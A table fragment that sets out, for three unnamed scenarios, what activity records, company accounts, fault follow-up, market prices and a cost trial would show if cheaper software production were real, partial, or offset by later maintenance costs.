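| Activity records | Finished work rises nearly as much as code | Code rises a lot and finished work a little, as reviews pile up | Finished work rises, then falls back as repairs take over |
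| Company accounts | Total hours halve, including those of reviewers and users | Programmers' hours fall, other people's don't | Projects come in cheap, then maintenance budgets grow |
| Follow-up of released code | Faults and the cost of changes are no higher | Faults and the cost of changes are about the same | More faults and leaks, and slower changes |
| Market prices | Quotes for comparable small applications eventually halve | Quotes fall slightly | Quotes fall, but support fees rise |
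| The trial, at acceptance | Cost at least 50% lower | Cost perhaps 10–30% lower | Cost at least 50% lower |
| The trial, after a year of upkeep | Most of the gap remains | A small gap remains | The gap is closing or gone |
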